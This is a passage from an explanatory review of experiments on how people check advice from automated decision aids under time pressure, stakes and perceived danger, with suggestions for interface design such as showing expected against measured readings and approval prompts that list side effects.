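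Research on other tasks has found similar results. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency greatly improved accuracy and also made people depend more on the automation.

People may read an aid's reasons less closely when they think the aid is reliable. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which participants knew the aid's reliability before each block of missions. High transparency helped them reject wrong advice from a less reliable aid, but it did not stop them from following wrong advice from a highly reliable one. If people read explanations closely only when they already expect errors, explanations will protect them least when the aid is most reliable.

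### Twelve seconds instead of twenty-five

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants in the vehicle task either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision.

In another experiment, *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), participants had 60 seconds per mission and took an average of 16.1 seconds to reach a correct decision when they had a recommendation. The displays differed somewhat between the two experiments, but it seems likely that the 25-second limit gave most people enough time and that the 12-second limit forced many to leave something out.

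With the shorter limit, participants used the aid less accurately and reported a higher workload. High transparency improved accuracy, but it did not reduce the harm from time pressure. As an invented example, suppose participants with a low-transparency display choose correctly on 80% of missions when they have 25 seconds and 74% when they have 12. If high transparency adds five points at both limits, accuracy rises to 85% and 79%, but it is still six points lower at the shorter limit.

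Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can affect how people process the information in a transparent display. That is plausible, because checking the bar chart takes several steps. The participant has to find the symbols on each path, see which scores they affect, and look for the same symbols and values on the chart. A hurried participant can read the chart and skip the map, so she sees the aid's conclusion without finding out what it missed. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note that in the time-pressure experiment, too, transparency helped people accept right advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice.

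Loft and colleagues varied the stakes, and Tatasciore and Loft varied the time limit. Neither experiment shows what people do when a decision is both urgent and risky, and adding their results together would predict it poorly. A calculator fee is the same when a person is in a hurry, but an eight-second check uses about a third of a 25-second limit and two thirds of a 12-second one. Higher stakes might therefore increase checking under the longer limit and have little effect under the shorter one. They might also lead hurried people to spend their few seconds on the most important score. Testing these possibilities would require an experiment that combines both levels of stakes with both time limits.

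### Letting people choose how much to see

If people often read a transparent display superficially, they might read it more carefully when they have asked for it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments with an aid that was right 80% of the time.

In the first experiment, 73 students each completed 150 missions. They could choose between low and high transparency for 50 of the missions, and the researchers set the level for the other 100. Each mission began with a six-second preview that showed the map, the weights and the level of risk, but not the vehicles' scores or the aid's advice. The students rated how difficult the mission looked, chose or confirmed the level of transparency, and then had up to 24 seconds to decide. They could earn a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars, and knew that mistakes on high-risk missions would reduce it more than other mistakes.

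In the second experiment, 88 students saw everything from the start of each mission and could switch to high transparency at any point within 30 seconds. This experiment did not vary risk.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Missions on which students chose high transparency | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 of 73 | 21 of 88 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 of 73 | 12 of 88 |

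Across both experiments, students chose high transparency on 41% of missions, although it didn't cost them any money or noticeably clutter the screen. They chose it more often when a mission looked hard. In the first experiment, they rated the difficulty of the missions on which they chose it at 5.5 out of 10 on average, and the others at 3.9. They chose it on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.10).

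Letting people choose the aid's transparency did not make them use it more accurately than fixing it at low or high. In the first experiment, students accepted 88% of correct advice with fixed low transparency, 92% with fixed high transparency and 91% when they could choose. No condition made them significantly better at rejecting wrong advice.

Tatasciore and colleagues rightly hesitate to conclude that people ask for too little information. Students chose high transparency mostly on harder missions, so comparing their accuracy with and without it would mix the effect of the display with the effect of mission difficulty. Some students may also have needed more practice. In the last block of the second experiment, people with fixed high transparency distinguished right from wrong advice better than people with fixed low transparency, but there was no such difference in the first block.

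Another way to direct people's attention is to mark the advice that most needs checking. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft gave 131 students an aid that was right 75% of the time, and for about half of them it also labelled its recommendations "somewhat" or "highly" confident. Students who saw these labels took longer over the less confident recommendations and rejected more of the wrong ones. They also rejected more of the right ones, so they were no more accurate overall than the other students. High transparency did make students more accurate, and this benefit did not differ significantly between the two groups.

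### Why risk changed one choice and not the other

Higher stakes led people to pay for a calculator but not to request a free explanation. No experiment has compared the two choices directly, so any reason given for the difference is a guess.

The simplest possibility is that the students in the later experiment didn't care much about the stakes. Tatasciore and colleagues consider this unlikely, because they described the bonus to participants in the same way as Loft and colleagues had, and it worked in the earlier experiment. But the same method may not have worked the second time. In the later experiment, risk affected neither the students' accuracy nor the time they took, as one would expect if they had ignored it. The bonus was also small, at most 30 dollars over 150 missions, or 20 cents per mission.

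The effect may also have been real but small. The published figures rule out a large effect but are compatible with anything from no increase to about seven percentage points more requests on high-risk missions.

If the students did care about the stakes, the difference may lie in what they were choosing. A calculator lets a participant test the recommendation, while high transparency shows more of the aid's reasoning, which the participant still has to compare with the map. The calculator therefore probably has a higher d in the rule for the same effort, which makes it the better choice for someone worried about a serious mistake.

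Timing may also help explain why difficulty influenced students in the first experiment and risk did not. They chose the level of transparency before they saw any recommendation, so they had no particular advice to doubt. They may have seen the display as help with a hard mission rather than a way to check the aid.

Finally, a fee may prompt people to consider whether each decision is worth the money, while a free option lets them settle into a habit. The 16 students who always or never chose high transparency could not have been responding to risk. But the other 57 varied their choice, so habit can't be the whole explanation.

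Researchers could separate these possibilities by showing people a recommendation and then offering the same people both a calculator and a transparent display, each sometimes free and sometimes for a fee. If risk increased the use of both, the order of events or the price would be the more likely explanation. If risk increased only the use of the calculator, people would seem to want to test the advice more than to have it explained.

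### The same information without a recommendation

People might examine the aid's calculations more closely if it gave no recommendation. Gegoff and colleagues tested this with 142 students, who completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. One group saw no additional information, another saw the aid's final score for each vehicle, and a third saw the scores and how the aid had calculated them. The recommendations were right on 82.5% of missions.

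| Average across the three groups | With recommendation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right vehicle | 89% | 85% |
| Seconds per correct decision | 16.1 | 17.4 |

Recommendations made people faster and more accurate. Students working with the aid also scored higher than the 82.5% they would have got by accepting every recommendation, so they must have caught some of its errors. Luggage screeners and face-matchers, by contrast, mostly did worse than their aids alone. The students in the vehicle task had enough time and all the evidence they needed, so a careful check could give a definite answer.

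After each decision, students in the two groups with additional information also judged whether that information had been accurate. They were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04), and Gegoff and colleagues take it as a sign that people scrutinise information more when they have no recommendation, but it is about one mission in 100. The students also knew they would be asked, which gave them a reason to check on every mission. A recommendation might reduce checking much more when people don't expect to be asked.

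The additional information significantly improved students' choice of vehicle only when they also had a recommendation. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that information helps only in combination with advice, but their data don't establish this, because the benefit did not differ significantly between the conditions with and without a recommendation (p = 0.28).

Showing the calculation had a clearer effect on speed. Students who saw how the aid had reached its scores took 15.7 seconds per correct decision, compared with 19.9 for those who saw only the final scores, although they had more to look at. A person who sees only a final score has to redo the sum to check it, whereas one who sees each condition and the amount the aid added for it can compare them with the map one by one. This can make a proper check quicker, which may partly explain why Loft and colleagues' participants bought fewer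 checks when their aid was more transparent.

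## How perceived danger changes checking

Loft and colleagues found that participants paid for more checks when more money depended on each decision. Many operators worry more about injury or death than about money, but experimenters can't put volunteers in physical danger. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer kept the payments the same for everyone and changed only what participants believed the task was about.

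The study's 72 students saw a blurry grid of nine digits for one second and decided whether it contained a 3. An automated system displayed its answer below the picture. Students who were unsure could look again for three seconds. Students gained 10 points for a right answer, lost 10 for a wrong one and lost 2 for a second look, and the points counted towards a cash bonus.

Some students believed they were screening for cancer with an "alarm system", which used red and green and reported "target" or "no target". The others believed they were sorting tissue into types A and B with a "decision aid", which used two shades of blue. Each student worked with one of three systems. "Silence" here means the system's verdict that the picture contains no 3.

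| System | Alarms that were right | Silences that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80% | 80% |
| Prone to false alarms | 60% | 80% |
| Prone to misses | 80% | 60% |

Students whose system was prone to false alarms often rechecked after both alarms and silences in the cancer story, but did so much less after either in the tissue story. Students with the miss-prone or balanced system rechecked silences more than alarms in both stories, even though the balanced system's alarms and silences were equally reliable.

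Wiczorek and Meyer write in their abstract that danger increased rechecking with all three systems, but their analysis found a change only with the system prone to false alarms. Even that result is uncertain, because each combination of system and story had about 12 students and the p-value was only just below 0.05. The cancer story also came with red warnings and the word "alarm", and these alone may have made people more careful.

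### Why people double-check a silence

A student who believes a false alarm reports a cancer that isn't there, while one who believes a wrong silence misses a real cancer, which is an omission error. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people dread the omission more, so they will accept an alarm that is right 80% of the time but not an equally reliable silence. The cancer story increased rechecks of silences more than rechecks of alarms, as this explanation predicts.

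Fear of omissions may also explain why false alarms led students to recheck silences. Earlier experiments found that frequent false alarms make people doubt a system's silences as well as its alarms, while frequent misses make them doubt only its silences. False alarms may be so conspicuous that they reduce trust in the whole system. Wiczorek and Meyer lean towards the view that people easily lose trust in silences after errors of either kind.

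The search task could explain part of the pattern more simply. Spotting a 3 settles the answer, but a student who hasn't found one after a second may have looked in the wrong place. Pictures without a 3 therefore leave more doubt, regardless of the cover story. This would explain why students with the balanced system also rechecked "tissue B" more than "tissue A", though neither was dangerous.

A second look was worth the same number of points whatever the story. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one gained 20 points. For a student who would otherwise copy the system, a second look that always revealed the truth was therefore worth 0.2 × 20 = 4 points after a verdict that was right 80% of the time, and 0.4 × 20 = 8 points after one that was right 60% of the time. Both figures exceed the 2 points deducted for looking again. Students who rarely rechecked in the tissue story were probably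 losing points, unless they had read the digits well in the first second. The thought of cancer may have led others to make checks that the points already justified.

### A ramp 70 metres up

The students knew that nobody could get hurt in the cancer story. Psychologists at Humboldt University in Berlin tried to make people feel in danger by using virtual reality. Their 65 participants travelled in a capsule to faulty equipment on another planet and walked out along a ramp to reset it. The atmosphere could damage the ramp, so they first had to diagnose its condition from four readings and apply the right protective coating. If they chose the wrong coating, the ramp cracked. Unless they hurried back, it then broke and they fell for a second and a half before the scene turned white. The ramp was half a metre above the ground in half of the trials and 70 metres above it in the other half.

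Thirty-one participants had an information aid, which reported whether the atmosphere was harmful and narrowed the cause from six possibilities to three. The other 34 had a decision aid, which named the exact condition and the coating to use. Both aids were always right. The researchers told participants only that the aid was very reliable and that they should verify its diagnosis every time.

Height changed people's behaviour but not how much they said they trusted the aid. At 70 metres, people with the decision aid opened more of the readings needed to confirm its diagnosis and took longer to decide. People with the information aid opened about the same share at both heights, as expected, since they couldn't reach a diagnosis without those readings.

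The decision-aid group checked less as the session went on and the aid kept being right, but this decline was much smaller at 70 metres. Even at that height, the group opened fewer readings than the information-aid group. The researchers concluded that people tend to check a more capable aid less, that danger weakens this tendency without removing it, and that experiments without danger may exaggerate it.

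The figures may overstate how protective danger is. The researchers excluded three people for never opening a reading on any trial, and these people had evidently accepted the aid's recommendations without checking even at 70 metres. The aid also never failed, so the experiment can't show whether the extra checking would have caught an error. In AutoCAMS, some people opened every necessary reading and still followed a false diagnosis.

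People also get used to danger. Participants rated the high ramp as less risky at the end of the session than at the start, and operators may work near the same hazard for years.

Stated trust can still help predict behaviour when something is at stake. In an experiment by Chancey and colleagues (2017), some participants expected to stay longer without extra pay if they did badly. Trust helped explain responses to the aid's errors in that group but not among the other participants. Differences in trust between people can therefore matter more under danger even if the average trust rating stays the same.

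### An officer's advice and a map

Perceived danger seems to reduce reliance on automation in some cases and increase it in others. In a route-planning experiment by Perkins and colleagues (2010), a story about driving hazards made people rely less on an automated planner. In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, Lyons and Stokes (2011) had 40 participants choose a route for a military convoy, using explicit guidance from a human aid and information from an automated map. When attack was more likely, participants followed the human aid less often, which suggests that they relied more on the map. Their stated intentions to rely on either did not change.

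The results may seem to conflict only because the automation did a different job in each experiment. Perkins's planner recommended a route, whereas the map in the other experiment supplied information about past attacks. The human aid gave no reasons for his route, which always conflicted with the map's information in the most dangerous scenario. Both results are therefore consistent with people giving less weight to an unexplained recommendation as danger increases, whether from a person or a machine. Neither result shows that people checked more, because someone can reject a recommendation without looking at any evidence.

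Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn used the convoy task to study trust directly (*In Automation We Trust?*). They criticised the earlier experiment for its small sample and because the consistency of the human aid's advice may have varied between trials. Each of their 126 students made one decision. The map supported the route with the fewest past bomb sites and the least enemy territory beside it, while an intelligence officer recommended another route in a 30-second video. Neither source supported the third route.

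Students who perceived more danger trusted the officer more, but their trust in the map was no different. Students who rated the danger one standard deviation above average trusted the officer about 0.23 standard deviations more. Students who found the task more demanding trusted the map less.

Pearson and colleagues contrast these findings with those of Lyons and Stokes, but the two experiments measured different things. Lyons and Stokes varied the danger and recorded people's choices. Pearson and colleagues showed everyone the same situation and asked how dangerous it seemed and how much they trusted each source. The students answered after choosing a route, so their choice may have influenced both ratings. For example, a student who had followed the officer onto a road with several bomb sites might feel more danger and also want to trust him.

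*Leading the Convoy* compares 126 students with 29 members of US special operations forces on this task. The soldiers perceived less danger and were more likely to choose the route that neither source had recommended. But they were also older, averaging 38 years to the students' 19, and their military experience could explain both differences, so the result doesn't show that feeling safe encourages exploration.

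### Money, stories and heights

Researchers describe money, frightening stories and virtual heights as ways of varying risk. The convoy scenarios mainly changed how likely an attack was, while the ramp changed how severe a fall would be. The methods also differ in who would be harmed and whether anything real is at stake.

Monetary stakes give participants a real gain or loss to weigh against the effort of checking. But the amounts are usually small, and an incentive to be accurate can lead people to avoid an aid instead of checking it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six hard questions about visual details in films. Participants could consult an AI system that was nearly always wrong, and could decline to answer. Some earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing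 for declining.

With money at stake, people consulted the AI on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and their rate of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. A second experiment, which reminded them of the stakes before each question, had similar results. Consulting the AI less often protected people from its wrong answers, but it would also have deprived them of right ones. People were still much less cautious than the payments warranted. In the first experiment, those with access to the AI declined to answer only 2% of the time when money was at stake, and they lost about six cents per question on average. They could have avoided any loss by always declining.

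A described danger can't harm participants, so its effect depends on whether they take the story seriously. A story can also make one kind of error seem worse than the other. A cancer scenario makes a miss seem worse than a false alarm, and in Skitka's reactor scenario, the threat of radioactivity made people prefer a shutdown more. Stories may therefore change which recommendations people doubt without making them more careful in general.

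A simulated fall can frighten people even when they know they are standing on a laboratory floor. They are more like a pilot, whose mistake would hurt her, than a cancer screener or a dispatcher, whose mistakes hurt others. Someone who is afraid for herself may check more, but she may also want to finish the task quickly. In the ramp experiment, people could deal with their fear by checking, because they were safe as long as they stayed inside the capsule.

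None of these experiments used more than one of the three manipulations with the same task and aid, so some of the differences between their results may come from the aids or from what participants could do when they had doubts.

### When danger also makes delay worse

In an emergency, the danger that makes a wrong decision serious often makes delay serious too. The expected-value rule shows why this matters. Suppose a check takes t seconds and never overturns good advice, and that each second of delay adds a probability g of suffering the same loss L that a wrong decision would cause. The cost of checking is then g·t·L, so a check pays when

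p·d·L > g·t·L, which simplifies to p·d > g·t

When a missed error and a delay risk the same disaster, the size of the loss cancels out, so a worse disaster gives the operator no reason to check more. Suppose the aid is wrong one time in ten and a check catches 80% of its errors, so p·d is 0.08. If each second of delay adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster, a check is worthwhile only if it takes less than eight seconds, whether the disaster would destroy a pump or a whole plant.

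In the experiments on digits and ramps, danger did not increase the penalty for delay. Participants lost 2 points for a second look in either story, and waiting in the capsule was as safe at 70 metres as at half a metre. These experiments therefore show how people respond when danger makes checking more attractive, but not when it also increases the penalty for checking.

To find out, researchers would have to vary danger and time together. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, varied both, but separately. They asked 302 online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI system's verdict and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on half of the 24 reviews, and people are right only about 55% of the time on this task without help. Each worker judged eight reviews under each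 condition:

- In the baseline condition, a correct answer earned 50 cents.
- In the loss condition, a wrong answer also lost 80 cents.
- In the deadline condition, a correct answer earned 50 cents only if it came within 30 seconds.

The threat of a loss made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's verdict, but it hardly changed their accuracy. The extra effort was reasonable because the gap between a right and a wrong answer (L in the rule) had grown from 50 cents to $1.30. But people can barely distinguish fake reviews from real ones, so a longer look had little chance of revealing an error (d stayed low).

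With the deadline, people took an average of 20 seconds instead of 30 and were slightly less accurate. Among those who also saw a written explanation of the AI's verdict, hurry seems to have made people worse at telling good advice from bad. The deadline made them less likely to correct a wrong answer when the AI was right, and less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. Haduong and Smith conclude instead that hurried people relied more on the AI, and a few workers did say this about themselves, but people who simply deferred more would have corrected more of their own mistakes.

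No participant faced the loss and the deadline at once, so the experiment can't show whether fear of a loss would slow people down when time is short. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, also used separate studies, one for time pressure and one for payment with feedback. Faulty AI answers still made people less accurate in both.

Sato and colleagues (2020) came closer by combining risk with workload, although a heavy workload isn't the same as a short deadline. Some of their participants believed they would have to repeat the experiment if they did badly. These participants reported slightly more trust in their aid than the others, but only when the workload was high. The threat had no overall effect on how people divided their attention.

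### Searching for a safer airport

Sadler, Battiste and colleagues varied risk while all participants were under time pressure in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*. Twelve airline pilots worked at a simulated ground station, finding diversion airports for six aircraft at a time, and an aid recommended a runway for each aircraft. For half of the aircraft, the best runway offered an 80% to 100% chance of landing on the first attempt. For the others, the best chance was only 40% to 65%, and a failed attempt would mean breaking off the approach.

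The researchers recorded checking and exploration separately. They counted a check when a pilot opened the weather report or approach chart for the recommended airport, and exploration when he asked about any other airport. In two thirds of the scenarios, the aid displayed its estimate of the chance of landing.

| Share of recommendations | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checked, estimate displayed | 28–34% | 41–44% |
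| Explored other airports, estimate displayed | 37–38% | 76–78% |
| Explored other airports, no estimate | 74% | 73% |

When pilots saw that a landing was risky, they explored about twice as often. They also checked somewhat more, but the increase was not statistically significant. Sadler and colleagues were puzzled that pilots seemed to accept the aid's risk estimate but not to accept that the airport it recommended was the best.

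The pilots' behaviour makes sense if exploration and checking serve different purposes. When an airport offers a 55% chance of a successful landing, finding a better one could add up to 45 percentage points, compared with at most 10 when the chance is already 90%. Even a pilot who fully trusts both estimates therefore has much more reason to search in the riskier case. The aid calculated that no better airport existed for any of these aircraft, but the pilots couldn't know that without looking.

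The experiment can't show what effect time pressure had, because every pilot worked under it. Sadler and colleagues also contradict themselves about whether pilots accepted high-risk recommendations more or less often than low-risk ones. The acceptance rates they report suggest less often, at 73% to 86% for high risk and 79% to 95% for low risk.

Danger affected how often pilots explored only when the aid displayed its estimate. Without the estimate, they explored just as often for the safer aircraft as for the riskier ones, although they could open all the data behind it. If the aid wrongly rated a dangerous diversion as safe, pilots would probably be less likely to look for a better airport.

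## What the experiments imply for interface design

In Sadler and colleagues' experiment, pilots looking for diversion airports searched more when a flight was riskier, but only if the screen displayed the risk. What the screen shows therefore affects what operators check and explore. Most of the experiments compared one or two displays at a single pace, so many of the suggestions below are inferences that researchers have yet to test under time pressure.

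### Putting the deciding evidence beside the advice

A quicker check is worth making in more situations. In the earlier emergency example, a check is worthwhile only if it takes less than eight seconds. An operator who must open three screens and spend 12 seconds should therefore accept the recommendation without checking it. If the designer puts the reading she needs next to the recommendation and the check takes four seconds, she should make it.

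To check a recommendation, an operator needs the reading that would look different if the aid were wrong. Displaying it may not be enough, since some AutoCAMS participants opened the right reading and didn't take it in. Showing the expected and measured values together would probably help, as in "flow expected with this fault: 40; measured: 22". The operator would still have to notice the mismatch, but wouldn't have to remember what the flow should be.

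There is fairly good evidence that effort and layout affect how operators check recommendations. AutoCAMS operators completed less of a check when it took more work, and students in the vehicle task decided faster when they could see how the aid had reached its scores. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. None of these studies tested a display of expected and measured values under a short deadline.

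The designer has to know in advance which reading distinguishes one fault from another. When a fault is new, the display may direct the operator's attention to the wrong place. The reading should also come from a sensor that the aid doesn't use, or a single failure could mislead both the aid and the operator.

### Conditions, commands or both

In Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, wrong commands harmed pilots' performance more than wrong status messages did. A display could combine the two, for example "Ice on tail: raise the nose", with the condition first to make it harder to skip. The pilot would get an instruction she can follow at once and a condition she can check against what she feels in the controls. No pilot in the experiment had both kinds of display, so the results don't show whether a hurried pilot would read both parts of the message.

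A command alone is best kept for cases like collision alerts, where crews have to comply without checking.

### Asking for a judgement before showing the advice

Some designers delay the advice so that people think about the problem first, which researchers call forced reflection. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three versions with people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants either answered before seeing the advice, waited 30 seconds for it or had to request it. Across the three designs, people followed wrong advice less often than when they were shown the advice and an explanation straight away. They gave their lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

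In Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles, people who answered first took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. An operator with several minutes can spare that time, but a pilot with five seconds to respond to a collision alert cannot.

A less demanding version would ask the operator for one fact, such as whether the flow is high or low, before showing the aid's diagnosis. She would then look at the evidence without that diagnosis in mind. None of the experiments described here tested this, and it would help only if the designer chose the right fact to ask about.

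### Alternatives, with what each one depends on

An operator who sees a single option may ask only whether it is acceptable. A grid operator's screen could instead show two options, "Cut supply: one district loses power" and "Reroute: nobody loses power if the neighbouring line holds". The second option includes the assumption she would need to check. A pilot on the Cheyenne flight could have used a similar note that the eastern route was clear only if the two storms stayed apart.

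The evidence for listing several options with their risks is indirect. Pilots in Sadler and colleagues' study responded to a displayed risk. But if an aid wrongly rates an option as safe, operators may be less likely to search for the information that would reveal the mistake, and several options from one aid may share the same error. Reading the options also takes time, so a designer should shorten the list as the deadline approaches.

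### Showing when a check has to begin

A countdown can make people hurry more than they need to. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the advice first left almost a third of the recommended time unused.

It may be better to show the last moment at which a check can begin. The spare time before then is

spare time = time left − time for the check − time for the action

Such a display might have helped Kerstholt's students, who saw the runner's fitness level but not how many seconds were left before collapse. Nobody has tested whether it would have changed their behaviour.

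Designers need to use cautious estimates of how long a check takes and how much time is left. If they use the average duration of a check, many operators will need longer and run out of time. A faulty sensor could also distort the estimate of the time left.

### Why approval prompts let bad proposals through

Many automated systems propose an action and wait for a person to approve it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well this approval step protects against bad proposals. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic controllers. Each descent contained a different conflict for the pilot to detect.

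Some of the conflicts were goal conflicts, in which the clearance itself was unsuitable. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, give the example of an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. Others were implementation conflicts, in which the automation did less or more than the pilot expected, or carried out the clearance in an undesirable way.

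Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst of all when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do.

A pilot can catch an impossible descent by comparing the clearance with the altimeter, but to catch a change that nobody requested, the pilot has to suspect it and look for it. Olson describes flight computers that delete the altitude restrictions for a descent whenever the pilot selects another runway. Their designers assumed that a new runway would usually mean landing in the opposite direction. A pilot who is only moving to a parallel runway still needs the restrictions, but has no reason to check whether the computer has deleted them.

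*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) found that pilots' high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to missed conflicts. General distrust of the automation evidently doesn't help pilots know where to look.

Loading clearances automatically saves time but can weaken checking, because pilots no longer have to read an altitude to enter it. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, pilots whose system loaded clearances automatically were less likely to notice an impossible instruction to descend. When the aircraft then climbed, they intervened late or in the wrong way, for instance by troubleshooting an autopilot that they presumed was faulty.

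Olson and Sarter's explanation implies that an approval prompt should show what will change beyond what the operator asked for, such as "Also deletes two altitude restrictions". But a long list of side effects would be useless to someone in a hurry. Designers can test a prompt by planting bad proposals. Hahn and Hansman (1992) used this method in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, sending pilots unacceptable clearances and recording whether the pilots noticed.

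### What Army aviators gained from giving consent

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), a US Army report dated November 2025, recommends that automation ask for consent before it takes over a task. In the experiment, 24 Army aviators had to track a moving target while watching warning lights, answering radio calls and managing fuel tanks. When a model estimated that the workload was too high, the automation either suggested taking over a task or took it over without asking. In half of the sessions, a panel also displayed the estimated workload and the thresholds for a handover.

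Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and that designers should normally leave it out. Their averages don't clearly support this:

| Average | Without panel | With panel |
|---|---|---|
| Workload rating after the session, out of 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Score for monitoring the lights | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Score on questions about what would happen next | 0.29 | 0.63 |
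| Score on questions about the wider situation | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Aviators multitasked and monitored better with the panel, and found the work about equally demanding with or without it. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of the efficiency and monitoring scores before the analysis so that higher numbers would mean more workload, and may then have misread the direction of the difference. The panel seems to have helped aviators predict events but slightly reduced their grasp of the wider situation, which is a weak case for removing it.

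The case for requiring operators' consent to handovers is stronger. Aviators scored 0.84 on questions about the wider situation when they controlled the handovers and 0.64 when they didn't. But one of these questions was about which tasks the automation had handled, which is easier to remember for someone who has just chosen them.

Aviators who controlled the handovers also watched the fuel task about half as much while it was automated. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as a sign of trust, but it could equally be complacency, since the automation performed at only about 80%. The experiment didn't measure whether aviators rejected bad proposals, so its results are compatible with Olson and Sarter's. Giving consent may help people keep track of what the automation is doing without making them good at judging its proposals.

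### Warnings, responsibility and compulsory checks

Designers sometimes add a warning that the aid can be wrong, or a reminder that the user is responsible. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested both with 93 people, mostly psychology students, who acted as recruiters. A dashboard rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, overrating two and underrating one each time. Participants had up to ten minutes per job to choose five applicants.

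One group read that similar systems had made errors and that checking was essential. A second group read that data-protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. The third group read only an explanation of how the dashboard worked.

| Average per participant | Basic instructions | Warned of errors | Told of responsibility |
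|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages visited, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on chatbot transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Right choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning increased checking on the measures in the first two rows, but not on most others. Stressing responsibility had no significant effect on checking, and neither instruction improved the choices. The task was easy enough that every group averaged more than four right choices out of five, which left little room for improvement.

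The second row suggests another reason: a general warning can lead people to check the wrong evidence and feel reassured by it. On the second job, the warned group did its extra checking in transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, which could not reveal any of the planted errors. They still rated their own decisions higher than the group with basic instructions did (4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72).

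Kupfer and colleagues also varied the dashboard's overview, which showed either a single matching score or separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. People made equally good choices with both. Kupfer and colleagues advise designers to avoid highly aggregated scores, but this result offers little support for that advice.

Requiring operators to check every recommendation isn't promising. The "Verify" prompt made no significant difference to Skitka's crews, and a compulsory 20-second check on each of 100 alarms would take 33 minutes of a shift. If only five of the recommended actions are irreversible, checking just those would take under two minutes.

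A system should require a check only when a mistake would be serious, the check is good enough to reveal it, and there is time to act on the result. It should require operators to enter a value they have to look up, such as the measured flow, because they can click "I have verified this" without opening anything. Designers can list the irreversible actions in advance. If the system required checks only when the aid's confidence was low, mistakes made with high confidence would go unchecked.

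This selective approach follows from the expected-value rule, but no one has tested it directly. Training with false diagnoses has better support, because it reduced commission errors in AutoCAMS. Kupfer and colleagues suggest planting errors in working systems and pointing out any that users overlook. That might suit recruitment, but for a control room it would be safer to plant the errors in a simulator.

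### A plant alarm with 90 seconds to act

A hypothetical example shows how these decisions fit together. A reactor is overheating and will pass its safe limit in 90 seconds. The aid diagnoses a blocked cooling valve and recommends switching to a backup valve, which takes 15 seconds. But the fault may be a failing pump, which the backup valve won't fix. The operator can test the diagnosis by adjusting the valve and watching the flow for 20 seconds. She could also stop the chemical feed, which takes 15 seconds and is safe whatever the cause, but halts production.

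The check and the repair together take 35 seconds, so the check must begin while at least that much time remains.

| Time left | What still fits | What the screen should offer |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | Check, repair and 55 seconds to spare | The diagnosis with expected and measured flow; both actions and their consequences; the check, with "start within 55 seconds" |
| 40 seconds | Check, repair and 5 seconds to spare | The check, with "start now"; both actions ready for use afterwards |
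| 20 seconds | Either action and 5 seconds to decide | The better action for an unchecked diagnosis, with the other beside it; no check |

The designer can work out the better action beforehand. Suppose the aid is wrong 10% of the time, relying on the backup valve when the pump has failed does 100 units of harm, and stopping the feed always does 15. Accepting the advice unchecked then does 0.1 × 100 = 10 units of harm on average, so with 20 seconds left it is better than stopping the feed. If the aid is wrong 30% of the time about this kind of fault, accepting its advice does 30 units of harm on average, and the screen should put stopping the feed first.

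If there is time for a check that catches 80% of errors and never overturns good advice, the operator does better by checking than by taking either action without a check. She loses 15 units when she finds an error and stops the feed, and suffers the full harm of 100 units when she misses one. With 10% of recommendations wrong, her average loss is 0.1 × (0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 100) = 3.2 units.

The items should stay in the same places as time runs out, so an operator doesn't have to learn a new layout with 20 seconds left. The option to check should turn grey when too little time remains to do it. The system could also start the better action itself when only 15 seconds remain, if plant managers have approved this in advance.

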